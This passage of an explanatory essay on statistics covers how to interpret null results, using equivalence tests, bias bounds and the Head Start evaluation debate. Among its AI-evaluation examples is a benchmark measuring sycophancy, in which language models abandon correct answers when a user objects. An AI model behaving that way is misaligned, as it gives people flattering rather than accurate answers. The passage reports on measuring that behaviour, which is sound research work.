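The numbers in the table depend on m and s_b, and a critic can fairly ask why anyone should trust a ratio based on a researcher's opinions. Strevens develops this objection in reply to Sober. To know how strongly an unsuccessful dig counts against an intermediate animal, scientists need the probability of finding nothing if the animal did exist. That depends on where it lived, what ate it, whether the ground preserved its bones and whether the expedition dug in the right place. The probability is an average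 over these background assumptions, weighted by how plausible each scientist finds them. Scientists may all agree that finding nothing counts against the animal, but unless they agree on how much, they can't tell whether it probably never existed or they haven't looked hard enough. Strevens therefore suggests reading the slogan as "absence of evidence is not *objective* evidence of absence."

Researchers can disagree more about biased studies, because they may not agree on the direction of the bias. Someone who expects a bias of +0.1 and someone who expects −0.2 would draw opposite conclusions from the same estimate of zero.

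The objection does not apply to a positive result in the fossil case, because nobody can find the fossil of an animal that never existed. A find settles the question whatever weights people give to their assumptions. A positive result from a weak study does not, so this objection, like the cancellation argument, applies to both positive and null results from such studies. Strevens, who set out to interpret the slogan and not to defend it, admits that his reading leads to "a rather extreme doctrine," in which unsuccessful searching never counts as scientific evidence that something does not exist unless scientists search everywhere.

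The better reply is that ignoring the bias is also a guess. A researcher who reports an ordinary confidence interval and takes it at face value has set both m and s_b to zero. The 2,981 in the table rests on that assumption, which is hard to believe when pupils chose their own groups. A researcher who discards the result has assumed that all sizes of bias are equally plausible. To compute the likelihood ratio, researchers have to write down the assumption they would otherwise make implicitly, so colleagues can dispute it.

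Researchers can also check whether their guess about the bias changes the conclusion. When they use the same study, with the same uncertainty of 0.2, to test an effect of 0.5 instead of 0.2, expected biases of +0.1, 0, −0.1 and −0.2 give ratios of about 61, 19, 6 and 1.8. People with these four expectations would disagree about how strong the evidence is, but all of them should count it against an effect of 0.5. For an effect of one standard deviation, even an expected bias of −0.2 gives a ratio above 1,000.

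Ratios that large are somewhat suspect because they assume that extreme biases are almost impossible. Suppose a researcher is 90% sure that the study in the top row has no bias, but allows a 10% chance of a serious problem, with a bias that could easily be 0.5 in either direction. Her ratio falls from 2,981 to about 96. The highest ratio that Perneger and Gayet-Ageron report, for a trial of omega-3 supplements against depression, is 10¹⁴⁶. The trial is very good evidence against the effect its researchers had in mind, but the chance that someone made a mistake in the data is far greater than one in 10¹⁴⁶.

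A researcher can base her guesses for m and s_b on calibration studies of the kind that Wu and colleagues propose, but she should settle on the figures before she sees the result. Otherwise, a supporter of the programme can see an estimate of zero, decide that the bias must have been −0.2, and in this way turn almost any null result into evidence that the programme works.

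## The view that it counts only against the effects it excludes

A likelihood ratio compares no effect with an effect of one particular size, and depends on how probable the researcher thinks each size of bias is. People who hold the third view ask only which effects the result excludes. If an effect large enough to matter is still possible, they call the study inconclusive, however close to zero the estimate was.

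### Equivalence tests

The standard method is an equivalence test. The researcher first fixes the margin. Suppose the school district decides that tutoring is not worth its cost unless it raises scores by 0.15 standard deviations, or 2.25 points on the maths test. She then runs the two one-sided tests that Harms and Lakens describe. The hypothesis is that the effect is 0.15 or more in one test, and −0.15 or less in the other. If the data would be surprising under both hypotheses, she rejects both and concludes that the effect is between −0.15 and 0.15.

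Suppose the estimate is 0 and the standard error is 0.05. The estimate is then three standard errors from each margin, so both p-values are about 0.001 and the claim passes. Checking whether the 90% confidence interval, here −0.08 to 0.08, is inside the margins gives the same answer more quickly. Researchers use 90% rather than 95% because each test uses one end of the interval and has its own 5% error rate. The true effect can't be beyond both margins at once, so the chance of wrongly passing the claim is still at most 5%.

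This puts the burden of proof on whoever claims there is no effect. With only 100 pupils in each group, the interval around an estimate of zero would run from −0.23 to 0.23, and the claim would fail. A very large study can also find an effect that is statistically significant but too small to matter, such as 0.05 with a standard error of 0.01.

### Widening the interval for bias

All of this assumes a fair comparison. For a weak design, the simplest correction is to decide on the largest bias that seems possible and extend the interval by that amount at both ends. If the bias could be as large as 0.10 in either direction, the interval in the example becomes −0.18 to 0.18, and the claim fails. In general, it passes only if

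size of the estimate + 1.645 × standard error + largest possible bias < margin

In the example, the claim fails once the possible bias exceeds about 0.07, or one point on the maths test. Including more pupils can offset some of the possible bias, as the table shows for an estimate of exactly zero and a margin of 0.15.

| Largest possible bias | Interval with a standard error of 0.05 | Pupils needed in each group for the claim to pass |
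|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.08 to 0.08 | about 240 |
| 0.05 | −0.13 to 0.13 | about 540 |
| 0.10 | −0.18 to 0.18 | about 2,200 |
| 0.15 | −0.23 to 0.23 | no number is enough |

If the bias could be as large as the margin, it could hide an effect that matters, however large the study is. Someone who sets no limit on the bias therefore can't exclude any effect, so their position is the same as the first view.

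In the original tutoring study, a district with a margin of 5.5 points wrongly dropped the programme. If it had allowed for a bias of up to six points, the 90% interval would have run from −8.5 to 10.5, and the district would have known that the study didn't settle whether to keep the programme.

### How much bias would it take?

Researchers often can't say how large the bias could be, but they can work out how much would overturn the claim and then argue about whether that much is plausible. This is called a sensitivity analysis. Rosenbaum and Silber (2009), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Equivalence and Difference in an Observational Study*, extended it to equivalence tests while studying whether premature babies discharged later from intensive care needed less unplanned medical care afterwards. For each amount of hidden bias, their method gives a range of possible p-values instead of a single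 one. They observe that very small biases can overturn some observational findings, while other findings withstand large biases.

Zubizarreta, Small and colleagues (2013), in *Stronger Instruments via Integer Programming in an Observational Study*, used the method to ask whether babies born a few weeks early should normally stay in hospital for one day or two. Babies who stay longer tend to be sicker, so comparing them with babies who leave sooner would be badly biased. The researchers used the hour of birth instead. In California, a typical baby born at three in the afternoon went home after 22 hours and one born at six in the evening after 43 hours, though there is no obvious reason for one to be healthier than the other. They formed 80,600 pairs of similar babies from the same hospital and year, with one baby born at an hour that usually led to a short stay and the other at an hour that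 usually led to a longer one.

Within two days of discharge, 1,061 babies in the short-stay group were readmitted to hospital, compared with 1,137 in the long-stay group. The ordinary test for a difference gave a null result (p = 0.105). Zubizarreta and colleagues set their margin at 500 readmissions caused or prevented, about 0.6% of the babies in each group. If the shorter stay had caused 500 of the 1,061 readmissions, that group would have had 561 without it, compared with 1,137 in the other group. If the hour of birth had been random, the probability of such an uneven split would have been about 10⁻⁴⁵. The test for 500 readmissions prevented gave about 10⁻²⁵.

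The hour of birth may not be random, because doctors can, for example, induce labour with drugs. So the researchers supposed that two babies with the same records could differ in their odds of being born at a short-stay hour by a factor of Γ, where Γ = 1 means equal odds. The equivalence claim held up to a Γ of about 1.5. To create that much bias, an unrecorded characteristic would have to double the odds of being born at a long-stay hour and quadruple the odds of readmission. It seems unlikely that the records missed a characteristic with such large effects.

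An equivalence test alone gives no such assurance. In *A comparison of outcomes of care in an open-bay and single-family room*, Stevens expresses "great confidence" that two designs of newborn intensive care unit led to the same rate of serious complications. Stevens bases this confidence on a large sample and on the similarity of the two groups, which was checked with equivalence testing and with propensity scores, a summary of the patients' recorded characteristics. Neither the sample size nor these checks limit the bias from unrecorded characteristics.

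### Positive and negative controls

A positive control can support a null result from outside the main comparison. It is a case with a known effect, which researchers include to show that they could have detected one.

Ferrara (2026) used a positive control in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, a study of whether language models can tell when someone has altered their internal computation. Ferrara altered eight models partway through ordinary benchmark questions, asked them whether anything had changed, and compared their reports with those from sham runs, in which nothing had been altered. The score was the probability that a model's report would rank an altered run above a sham one, so guessing would give 50%. Over 11,216 pairs of runs, the score was about 50.07%. To check that the questions and scoring could detect the ability if a model had it, Ferrara trained a copy of one model to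 report such changes and put it through the same procedure. The trained copy classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs correctly.

This rules out a broken instrument, though a near-perfect performer is easy to detect. A positive control with an effect about the size of the margin would be more convincing. The null result also covers only the reports that Ferrara scored. One model gave the same yes-or-no answer in every scorable run, but its stated confidence was lower when its computation had been altered. That confidence separated altered from unaltered runs with a score of 64.7%.

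A positive control also does little to rule out confounding. If the district added a reading programme known to work and found the expected benefit, it still would not know whether the pupils who signed up for maths tutoring had started six points behind.

Researchers can check for bias with a negative control outcome, which the treatment cannot affect but the bias can. In a study of maths tutoring, spelling marks might serve this purpose. If the tutored pupils are well behind their classmates in spelling, the groups were probably different from the start, and the null result in maths is suspect. The calibration studies that Wu and colleagues propose work on the same principle.

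If the two groups are level in spelling, that is reassuring, but it is another null result with its own chance error. Suppose the spelling gap is zero with a standard error of 0.05, and the bias is the same in both subjects. The spelling marks then limit the bias to about 0.08. Adding this to the interval for maths gives −0.16 to 0.16, which is slightly too wide for a margin of 0.15. Subtracting the spelling gap from the maths gap gives a narrower interval. If the chance errors in the two subjects are independent, they are unlikely both to be large, so the interval is only −0.12 to 0.12, which is within the margin.

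Both calculations depend on the bias being the same in the two subjects. Pupils who signed up because they found maths especially difficult would be level with other pupils in spelling but behind them in maths, so the control would not detect the bias in maths. Last year's maths marks would be a better control.

Researchers can apply the same idea to the treatment by adding a placebo. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, studied what happens when a newer version of a language model takes over the grading of research proposals. To test whether the old and new versions gave different scores because they knew different things, Zhang and Yang gave both the same facts about each proposal. This changed the gap between the versions' scores by only 0.06 standard deviations. The placebo, irrelevant facts in the same format, also moved the scores, and Zhang and Yang attribute the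 small change to the format rather than the content. They say that without placebos they would have overclaimed three of their effects.

### Equivalence claims about AI models

Developers often compress a language model, for example by storing its parameters less precisely, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. They then report that its accuracy on a benchmark has hardly changed. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 such claims from research papers, official model descriptions and software vendors. None had an equivalence margin set in advance. None came with the answers to individual questions on the tasks it relied on, so readers could not run an equivalence test themselves, and five came with too little information for any numerical assessment. Singh does not say that any of the claims is false.

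One of Singh's own experiments shows how little a small difference in accuracy can establish. Two compressed versions of the same model answered 1,000 school maths problems and finished 0.58 percentage points apart. But on 9.1% of the problems only the first was right, and on 8.5% only the second was, so they disagreed on 17.7% in all. The number of questions needed for an equivalence test depends on this disagreement:

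questions needed = (1.645 + 0.842)² × disagreement rate ÷ margin²

The 0.842 gives the test 80% power if the true difference is zero. For a margin of two percentage points, the test requires 2,730 questions, nearly three times as many as the models had answered. Halving the margin would quadruple the number required.

Passing such a test would still show only that average accuracy is about the same. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons from public records, mostly of compressed models with their originals. In 145 of them the two models had identical accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. Someone who relies on a model for one kind of question could be worse off after a change that leaves average accuracy unchanged.

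Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, are more careful about which null results they claim. They examined a benchmark for sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to give up a correct answer when the user objects. The benchmark's scripted objection includes an instruction to answer concisely, and they tested whether its position mattered by moving it into the original question. The move lowered the rate at which the model Llama-3.1-8B adopted the user's view by 5.1 percentage points. For the model Qwen3-4B, the rate rose by 0.7 points over 196 questions. They had fixed a margin of 4.5 points beforehand, and the equivalence test gave a p-value of 0.0415, so they call the Qwen3-4B result a confirmed null.

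Gupta and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Qwen3-4B with 36 multiple-choice questions. The rate fell by 7.8 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). They call this result unresolved because it failed the equivalence test even with a margin of 15.2 points. Many researchers would have reported this result, too, as no effect.

A bias of only 0.2 points would be enough to overturn the confirmed null, because its p-value implies a 90% interval that ends at roughly 4.3 points. The limit on reply length is an obvious possible source of bias. Qwen3-4B's replies reached it in 21% of cases with the instruction in one position and 38% with it in the other, and a reply cut off before it gives an answer counts as not giving in. The researchers found no sign that this mattered, and adjusting for it changed the difference between the two models by only about 0.15 points. This is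 only slightly reassuring, since a change of that size is close to the 0.2 points that would overturn the null.

### Who chooses the margin?

A researcher can make equivalence easier to claim by choosing a wide margin, and even a margin with a respectable source can be disputed. Harms and Lakens illustrate the method with invented data from 664 people with back pain, half of whom take meditation classes. Their margin is 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre pain scale, the difference at which patients say they feel "slightly better". Pain falls by 1.9 millimetres more in the meditation group, which easily supports equivalence under that margin. But to decide how many patients they needed, they used a different smallest worthwhile effect, 0.30 standard deviations, which they imagine coming from experts and which is about 4.5 millimetres in these data. At the strict 1% error rate they use, the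 interval for the difference runs from −4.6 to 0.8 millimetres, so it would fall just outside a margin based on the experts' figure, and they could not claim equivalence.

How well the finding in the study of newborns withstands hidden bias depends heavily on the choice of 500 readmissions as the margin. Five hundred is only 0.6% of the babies, but it is nearly half of the 1,061 readmissions in the short-stay group. A hospital might well care about an effect less than half that size. By the same calculation, a claim with a margin of 200 would hold only up to a Γ of about 1.05, so a very slight hidden bias could overturn it.

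Gupta and colleagues say they used a wider margin for the multiple-choice comparison because they had fewer questions. This is a mistake, because how large an effect must be to matter does not depend on the number of questions. With a margin of 15.2 points, an effect three times the size of the one they found in Llama-3.1-8B would count as negligible.

Some researchers avoid choosing a margin by reporting the smallest one their data would pass. Ferrara set no margin and reports that the models' scores were within 0.15 percentage points of guessing. Zhang and Yang also report the effect sizes their null results exclude, such as 0.143 standard deviations or more for supplying the same facts. When an AI model fails every attempt in a series, an upper limit on its success rate likewise shows what the results exclude.

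Reporting a limit in this way does not raise the error rate, because the confidence interval is the same whatever margin a reader later compares it with. A district that needs an effect of at least 0.10 and one that needs at least 0.30 can both use it. The rule about fixing the margin in advance applies to researchers who want to call an effect negligible. If they choose the margin afterwards, nobody knows whether they would have admitted that they couldn't call the effect negligible if the interval had been slightly wider.

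### What limits the bias?

A district can set the margin for itself, because the margin depends on its values and costs, but the limit on the bias is a factual claim that may be wrong. A sensitivity analysis shows how much bias would overturn the conclusion, but not how much there is.

For the tutoring study with a standard error of 0.05, the tolerable bias was one point on the maths test. Pupils who sign up for extra help could easily be more than one point behind, so the study can't rule out an effect of 0.15 standard deviations. But if their teachers are confident that the volunteers were no more than six points (0.4 standard deviations) behind or ahead, the study still excludes effects larger than about 0.48, or seven points, which is enough to reject an expensive programme that has to raise scores by ten points.

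AI evaluators can often keep the bias small by giving both versions of a model the same questions under the same conditions, but they also have to score the answers the same way. Singh found that applying a different rule for picking out the final answer to the same written answers changed one model's accuracy on a set of maths problems from 23.2% to 56.6%. If two research teams each tested one version and used different rules, the resulting bias could be much larger than a margin of two points.

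A fixed limit on bias can also discard useful evidence. Suppose the researcher's best guess is that there is no bias, with a standard deviation of 0.05, so she is about 95% sure that any bias is smaller than 0.10. If she uses 0.10 as her limit, an estimate of zero with a standard error of 0.05 does not exclude an effect of 0.15. Yet the likelihood ratio for the same result favours no effect over an effect of 0.15 by more than nine to one. The answers differ because the widened interval allows for the largest bias and a large sampling error in the same direction, while the likelihood ratio reflects how rarely the two occur together. Someone who must guard against the worst case, perhaps because she is deciding whether to release an AI system, has a reason to prefer the interval. But a district choosing which of several programmes to study next would lose useful information if it treated this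 result as no evidence.

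## Which way the bias runs when groups are not formed by chance

The direction of a bias can matter as much as its size. A researcher who widens an interval by six points at each end allows for bias in either direction. If she knew that the bias could only count against the treatment, she would extend only the upper end, and a substantial benefit would remain possible despite a null result. She would extend only the lower end if the bias could only favour the treatment, and the null result would then rule out benefits as firmly as one from an unbiased study. American researchers argued about the direction of bias in the early 1970s, after an evaluation found that the country's largest preschool programme did little or nothing for children's test scores.

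### The Westinghouse study

Head Start provides preschool education, health care and meals for children from poor families. It began in 1965 and was so popular that the government raised its first-year budget from $17 million to $103 million. By 1969 the Office of Economic Opportunity, which ran the program, wanted a quick and cheap evaluation and hired the Westinghouse Learning Corporation and Ohio University to do it. *Evaluating Project Head Start* (Barnow, 1973) describes what they did.

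The children had already left Head Start, so nobody could assign them to it at random. The Westinghouse researchers took 104 centres, 75 with summer programmes and 29 with full-year ones, and sampled eight former participants from each of the first three school grades. They compared them with children from the same neighbourhoods who had been eligible for Head Start but had not attended, matching the two groups on age, sex, ethnic group and kindergarten attendance. They had no test scores from before the programme, so they adjusted for an index of social position based on the occupation and education of the head of the household.

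Most of their analyses showed zero or negative effects for the summer programmes and small positive effects for the full-year programmes. The researchers judged the effects too small to matter in practice and recommended replacing the summer programmes with full-year ones. *Assessing the Evaluations of Early Childhood Education Programs* quotes their conclusion that summer Head Start was "ineffective in producing any persisting gains".

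### Why matching can make a useful programme look harmful

The psychologists Donald Campbell and Albert Erlebacher replied in 1970 with *How Regression Artifacts in Quasi-Experimental Evaluations Can Mistakenly Make Compensatory Education Look Harmful*. They argued that programmes like Head Start go to the neediest children, and that evaluators then look for a control group among the untreated children nearby, who are often more able. They claimed that matching the children, or adjusting for their earlier scores, still leaves a bias against the programme.

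*Conditions for the Presence or Absence of a Bias in Treatment Effect* (Barnow, 1972) turned their argument into a formal model, which shows how matching can fail to make the groups comparable. Suppose that the programme has no effect, and that true ability averages 4 among the Head Start children and 6 among the other children, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. Ability is measured by a test whose error also has a standard deviation of 1.

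An evaluator now pairs a Head Start child who scored 5 with another child who also scored 5. Her score is above her group's average, so she was probably a little lucky, and children like her have an average true ability of 4.5. The other child's score is below his group's average, so he was probably unlucky, and children like him have an average true ability of 5.5. Their luck on the first test does not carry over to a second, so they then score 4.5 and 5.5 on average, and the evaluator concludes that Head Start lowered the first child's score by a point. Adjusting for the first score by regression gives the same answer. In Barnow's simulation of 2,000 children, the programme had no effect but appeared to lower scores by 0.9955 points.

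### How large the bias is

Barnow's 1973 paper gives a formula for the bias in a more general model. A child's later score is

later score = constant + b × prior ability + true effect (if enrolled) + chance error

The evaluator observes only a test score, which equals prior ability plus an error unrelated to enrolment. The reliability of that score, P, is the share of its variance that comes from real differences in ability, so a test with no error has a reliability of 1.

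If the evaluator could compare children of equal ability, the difference between the groups would be the true effect. She compares children with equal scores instead, so the difference also includes b times whatever gap in ability remains between the enrolled children and the others.

Suppose the groups' average abilities differ by g (negative if the enrolled children are behind), ability has variance W within each group, and the error in the scores has variance U. Within a group, children whose scores differ by one point differ in ability by only W/(W + U) points on average, because some of the difference in scores is error. The groups' average scores differ by g, because the errors average out. Adjusting for the score therefore removes W/(W + U) of the gap and leaves U/(W + U).

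The remaining step is to express this in terms of quantities that researchers usually report. Let V be the variance of ability among all the children, and r the correlation between ability and enrolment. Then W is V(1 − r²), because r² is the share of the variance that lies between the groups, and U is V(1 − P)/P, from the definition of reliability. Substituting these gives

bias = b × g × (1 − P) / (1 − P × r²)

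Suppose b is 1, so a one-point advantage in ability is worth one point later. The Head Start children start five points behind, and the test has a reliability of 0.7. If the groups are of equal size and ability has a standard deviation of 10, r² is 0.0625. Adjustment then leaves 31% of the gap (0.3/0.956), so the bias is about −1.6 points. A programme that raises scores by 1.6 points would appear to have no effect, and one that raises them by one point would appear harmful.

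The less reliable the measure, the larger the benefit that can disappear.

| Reliability of the measure of prior ability | Share of the five-point gap left after adjustment | Real gain that would appear as zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11% | 0.5 points |
| 0.7 | 31% | 1.6 points |
| 0.5 | 52% | 2.6 points |
| 0.25 | 76% | 3.8 points |

The bottom row may be closest to the Westinghouse study, which used parents' occupation and education in place of a test. If such an index had a correlation of 0.5 with children's ability, it would work like a test with a reliability of 0.25. Head Start could then close three quarters of a five-point gap and still appear to have no effect. Nobody knows the real correlation or gap. If early ability matters less for later scores (for example, if b is 0.6), the bias shrinks in proportion.

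An evaluator who has earlier scores might compare the children's gains instead. This removes the bias in Barnow's 1972 model, but only because nobody's ability in the model grows between the tests. If more able children also learn faster, the gap widens even without a programme, and Head Start again appears to do harm. Campbell and Erlebacher knew about this remedy but called gain scores "treacherous quicksand".

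As long as ability helps later scores, everything in the formula except g is positive, so the bias has the same sign as g. A programme looks worse than it is if its children start behind, and better if they start ahead. The Westinghouse data probably contain examples of both. In all ten subsamples Barnow examined, children who had attended kindergarten came from significantly better-off families than those who had not. Kindergarten seemed very effective for white children, with an estimated gain of 3.5 points on the main ability test in one subsample, but Barnow thought the estimates were probably inflated and declined to recommend expanding kindergartens on that evidence.

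### Selection on the score itself

Barnow argued in 1972 that Campbell and Erlebacher's claim was too general. Suppose a Head Start centre tests every child and admits those who score below the average. The admitted children will be less able on average than the others, but if the evaluator adjusts for that score, the bias is zero in theory. In a simulation with 2,000 children, it was 0.02 points. If the centre instead admits children whose true ability is below average, the theoretical bias is −1.31 points, even with the same children and the same test.

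If the centre decides by the score alone, enrolment reveals nothing about a child's ability beyond what her score already indicates, because all the children with a given score get in or none do. The evaluator therefore has no remaining gap in ability to mistake for an effect. The formula above does not apply, because it assumes that errors on the test are unrelated to enrolment, whereas here a child who has a bad day on the test is more likely to be admitted.

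Evaluators can use this deliberately. Campbell himself had recommended it in 1969, as the "regression discontinuity design", to administrators who were unwilling to assign places by lottery. It needs more children than a lottery for the same precision, because the evaluator has to separate the effect of the programme from the effect of the score that determined admission. Goldberger (1972) calculated in *Selection Bias in Evaluating Treatment Effects* that it needs nearly three times as many.

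A centre can also admit children partly by chance. In another of Barnow's examples, it admits 90% of the poorest third of children, half of the middle third and 10% of the richest third, choosing at random within each. The enrolled children are much less able on average, but there is again no bias if the evaluator adjusts for socio-economic status.

Goldberger called the general criticism of such evaluations "seriously misleading", and his logic was right, because the fact that the treated children started behind does not prove that an adjusted estimate is biased against the programme. But this does little to support the Westinghouse result. Participation in Head Start was voluntary, and there is no sign that centres admitted children by a cutoff on the index the researchers later used. Campbell pointed out that even if centres had chosen children by socio-economic status, they may have measured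 it differently from the evaluators, which would leave some bias. A director who had met the families could also have known a lot about a child's needs that no index of occupation and education would record.

The Westinghouse researchers' defence was no better. One of them, Victor Cicirelli, argued that a small difference in socio-economic status between the groups could produce only a small bias. Barnow replied that nobody could say this without knowing how socio-economic status and ability were related. If the socio-economic index is a poor guide to ability, children with almost identical scores on it can differ greatly in ability. He was equally critical of Campbell and Erlebacher for assuming that Head Start children came from a less able population, because nobody could test that assumption when families had chosen whether to take part.

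### What Barnow found in the same data

Barnow reanalysed the Westinghouse data in his 1973 paper. He used data on individual children, whereas the original researchers had compared neighbourhood averages. He replaced the single index with separate variables for each parent's education and occupation, and added others such as income and the number of children in the family. He also allowed the effect of Head Start to differ between ethnic groups and between two-parent and mother-only families.

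Among first-graders in two-parent families, the largest group came from areas with summer programmes. In that group, the Head Start children scored 0.17 points lower than the others on the main ability test. With 623 children and a standard deviation of about 3.6, that is a null result. But the Head Start families had lower incomes ($5,049 a year against $5,859) and more children. Barnow used the relationship between family background and scores in the control group to predict that the Head Start children would have scored 0.76 points lower than the others without the programme. The difference between 0.76 and 0.17 suggests a gain of about 0.6 points, or 0.16 standard deviations. This estimate corrects only for the disadvantages that the researchers recorded.

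The estimated effect also varied by race and family structure. For Black children in this group, it was 1.6 points, which Barnow converted to between six and eight IQ points. For white children it was slightly negative, though white first-graders from mother-headed families seemed to benefit. Barnow concluded that Head Start may have an immediate effect for minority children and for white children from mother-headed families.

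He estimated effects for several kinds of children in ten subsamples, so some estimates would probably have looked impressive by chance. His significance test for Black children also showed only that the effect on them differed from the effect on white children, which is easier to show when the estimate for white children is below zero. The reanalysis is better evidence that the Westinghouse study could have missed a benefit than that Head Start helped these particular groups.

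Barnow found no evidence that the gains lasted. The effects were mostly small for Black children in the second and third grades, but these were different children, who had attended Head Start in its earlier years. The programme may have improved since then, or the centres may have changed how they chose children. Other studies followed the same children over time and mostly found that gains from preschool seldom outlasted the first year of school, which is better evidence that the gains fade.

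Barnow also compared the groups' family backgrounds and found no significant difference in nine of the ten subsamples. He took some reassurance from this but said it did not guarantee an unbiased estimate. Two of those subsamples had fewer than 80 children, so a sizeable difference could easily have gone undetected. The data also lacked information on factors such as parents' attitudes to education. Barnow thought nobody could ever establish whether the Westinghouse data could give an unbiased answer.

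### Evidence that the bias often favours the treatment

The Head Start debate was about a programme for children who were already behind. Medicine has many comparisons in which doctors and patients chose treatments for varied reasons. *Comparison of evidence of treatment effects in randomized and nonrandomized studies* (Ioannidis, Haidich and colleagues, 2001) covered 45 medical questions that researchers had studied with both methods, in 240 randomized trials and 168 non-randomized studies. The effect was larger in the non-randomized studies for 28 questions and larger in the randomized trials for 11, an imbalance that would rarely occur by chance (p = 0.009).

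This supports Rossi's belief that weak designs tend to make treatments look better than they are. If they do, a null result from a weak design is stronger evidence against the treatment than it seems. But the split was 28 to 11, so assuming that the bias favoured the treatment would have been wrong for about a quarter of the questions. Selection may not explain the whole imbalance, because researchers might be less likely to publish a small non-randomized study that found no effect.

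Results from the two kinds of study agreed fairly well on which treatments had large effects (correlation 0.75), but much less on the size of those effects. The odds ratio, which measures how much a treatment changes the odds of an outcome, differed at least twofold for a third of the questions. Most of these gaps could have been due to chance, since the results differed by more than chance would explain for only seven questions (16%). That share fell to 8% when Ioannidis and colleagues included only prospective studies, which follow patients forward from the start of treatment.

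Education also has examples of bias in favour of a programme, even among pupils who start behind. Title I is a federal programme that pays for extra teaching in American schools with many poor pupils. *Methodologically Based Discrepancies in Compensatory Education Evaluations* (Trochim, 1982) combined several hundred evaluations of it and showed that the results depended on the design. Evaluators who compared pupils with national test norms consistently found that the programmes worked, while those who used a regression discontinuity design found that they had no effect or were slightly harmful.

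One possible explanation that Trochim considers is the statistical effect that Campbell and Erlebacher described, but here it favours the programme. In the norm-referenced design, the evaluator assumes that without extra help pupils would keep their place in the national ranking. Suppose a school picks pupils for their low scores on a test with a reliability of 0.7. Pupils who scored ten points below average will, on average, score only seven points below it next time, even if nobody helps them. If the evaluator uses the selection test as the starting point, that three-point rise looks like a benefit of the programme. The pupils appear to improve because their bad luck on the selection test does not repeat itself, whereas in the matching example luck on the first test made children of different ability look alike.

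Barnow's and Goldberger's results do not by themselves justify believing the regression discontinuity evaluations, and so the null result. The design is unbiased only if schools keep to the cutoff and the evaluator correctly models how earlier scores relate to later ones. Trochim also discusses possible biases in these evaluations, including problems with how schools assigned pupils to the programme. A teacher who gives a place to a struggling pupil who scored just above the cutoff is selecting on ability again, and that would bias the estimate against the programme.

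Later research on Head Start has not settled the direction either. Shager, Schindler and colleagues (2013), in *Can Research Design Explain Variation in Head Start Research Results?*, expected weaker designs to understate its benefits, for the reason Campbell and Erlebacher gave. Across the 28 programmes they analysed, the average short-term effect was 0.33 standard deviations in randomized studies and 0.26 in the others, but the difference was not significant.

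That is a null result about bias, and it does not rule out much. Given the standard errors of the two averages, non-randomized studies could understate the effect by nearly 0.3 standard deviations or overstate it by about 0.15. Shager and colleagues also left out regression studies whose groups were not comparable at the start. Campbell and Erlebacher's objection applies most strongly to those studies, so leaving them out would make any bias against Head Start harder to find.

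### Measuring the bias against an experiment

A more direct way to measure bias is to take a randomized experiment, keep its treatment group, and replace its control group with people who were not randomly assigned. The difference between the new estimate and the experimental one is the bias, apart from chance error. Zurovac, Cook and colleagues (2021), in *Absolute and Relative Bias in Eight Common Observational Study Designs*, combined 39 such comparisons. Most were about school achievement, and others were about subjects such as job training and welfare.

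They classified the non-randomized designs by whether they had each of three features:

- a pretest, meaning a measure of the outcome (or something close to it) from before the treatment
- a local comparison group, which for education meant pupils in the same school district
- a rich set of other characteristics to adjust for, from at least four areas such as demographics, education, income and geography

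For a design with all three, their Bayesian analyses put the probability that the bias was within 0.10 standard deviations of zero at 59% for a single estimate and 83% for the average of all the estimates in a study. Their other analyses put it at 86% and 100%. The Bayesian figures are lower because those analyses account for more sources of variation and use evidence about one design to inform the estimates for others.

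These findings don't apply to non-randomized studies in general. For studies with none of the three features, the probability of such a small bias was between 17% and 29% in the Bayesian analyses and no more than 10% in the others. A pretest alone raised it to between 39% and 70%, depending on the analysis.

Without any of the features, the bias also tended to make the programme look less effective than it was. Before any modelling, it averaged between −0.34 and −0.48 standard deviations, and for one outcome it reached −2.10. One would expect this if researchers compared people in difficulty with better-off people elsewhere. Rossi expected the opposite from weak designs. The Bayesian analysis, which pulls extreme averages towards those of similar designs, shrank the average bias to −0.10.

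The best and worst designs differ enough to change what a null result means. For example, a study might estimate an effect of zero with a standard error of 0.05. If we put the Bayesian averages for a single outcome into the likelihood-ratio formula, this result favours no effect over an effect of 0.2 standard deviations by about four to one when the design has all three features. When the design has none of them, the ratio is one, so the result favours neither.

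The Westinghouse study had a local comparison group but no pretest, and it is debatable whether its other information was rich enough to count. For local designs without a pretest, the probability of a bias within 0.10 was between 20% and 54%. Before modelling, their average bias slightly favoured the programme. So the Westinghouse design alone gives no good reason to think that the study was biased against Head Start, and any such reason has to come from what is known about the children.

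Each design's figures come from a different set of studies, as few as three for one design, so some of the differences may be due to the programmes rather than the designs. To address this, another group of researchers completed six comparisons that each included all eight designs, and Zurovac and colleagues report that these comparisons largely replicated the pattern. For the design with all three features, the probability of a bias within 0.10 was at least 90% for a single outcome, even in the Bayesian analysis. It is still unclear how well these figures apply outside social policy.

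### What to find out about selection

In all the examples with a control group, the direction of the bias depends on how the treated people would have done without the treatment, compared with untreated people who look the same in the researcher's records. If they would have done worse, the bias is against the treatment, even if the two groups have the same average on everything the researcher recorded. If they would have done just as well, there is no bias, however much the groups differed at the start.

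To work out which way the bias runs, a reader has to know who decided which people got the treatment, what factors they based the decision on, and how accurately the researcher measured those factors. Some possibilities for extra teaching follow.

| How pupils got a place | What the researcher compares | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers chose pupils they knew to be struggling | Pupils with the same earlier test score | Against the programme |
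| The school took everyone below a cutoff score | Later scores, adjusted for that same score | None, if the school kept to the cutoff |
| The school took everyone below a cutoff score | National ranking before and after, starting from that score | In favour of the programme |
| Ambitious parents applied | Pupils with the same earlier test score | In favour of the programme |

Several of these can happen at once. Head Start centres may have looked for the neediest children, while the parents who enrolled them may have cared more about education than neighbours with the same income. The first would bias the Westinghouse estimates against the programme, and the second would bias them in its favour. The recorded differences in income and family size make the first more plausible for the summer first-graders, so their null result is weak evidence that Head Start did nothing for them. But without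 a record of how families and centres made their decisions, nobody can be sure that the net bias was negative, let alone large enough to hide a worthwhile gain.

If the researcher in the tutoring study adjusts for the previous year's marks, the remaining bias is likely to be smaller than six points, but it could make tutoring look either better or worse than it is. Some pupils may have signed up because they were struggling more than their marks suggested, and others because they were unusually determined to improve. Unless the researcher asks them why they came, she has to keep the interval wide on both sides.

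## How much a contaminated control group hides

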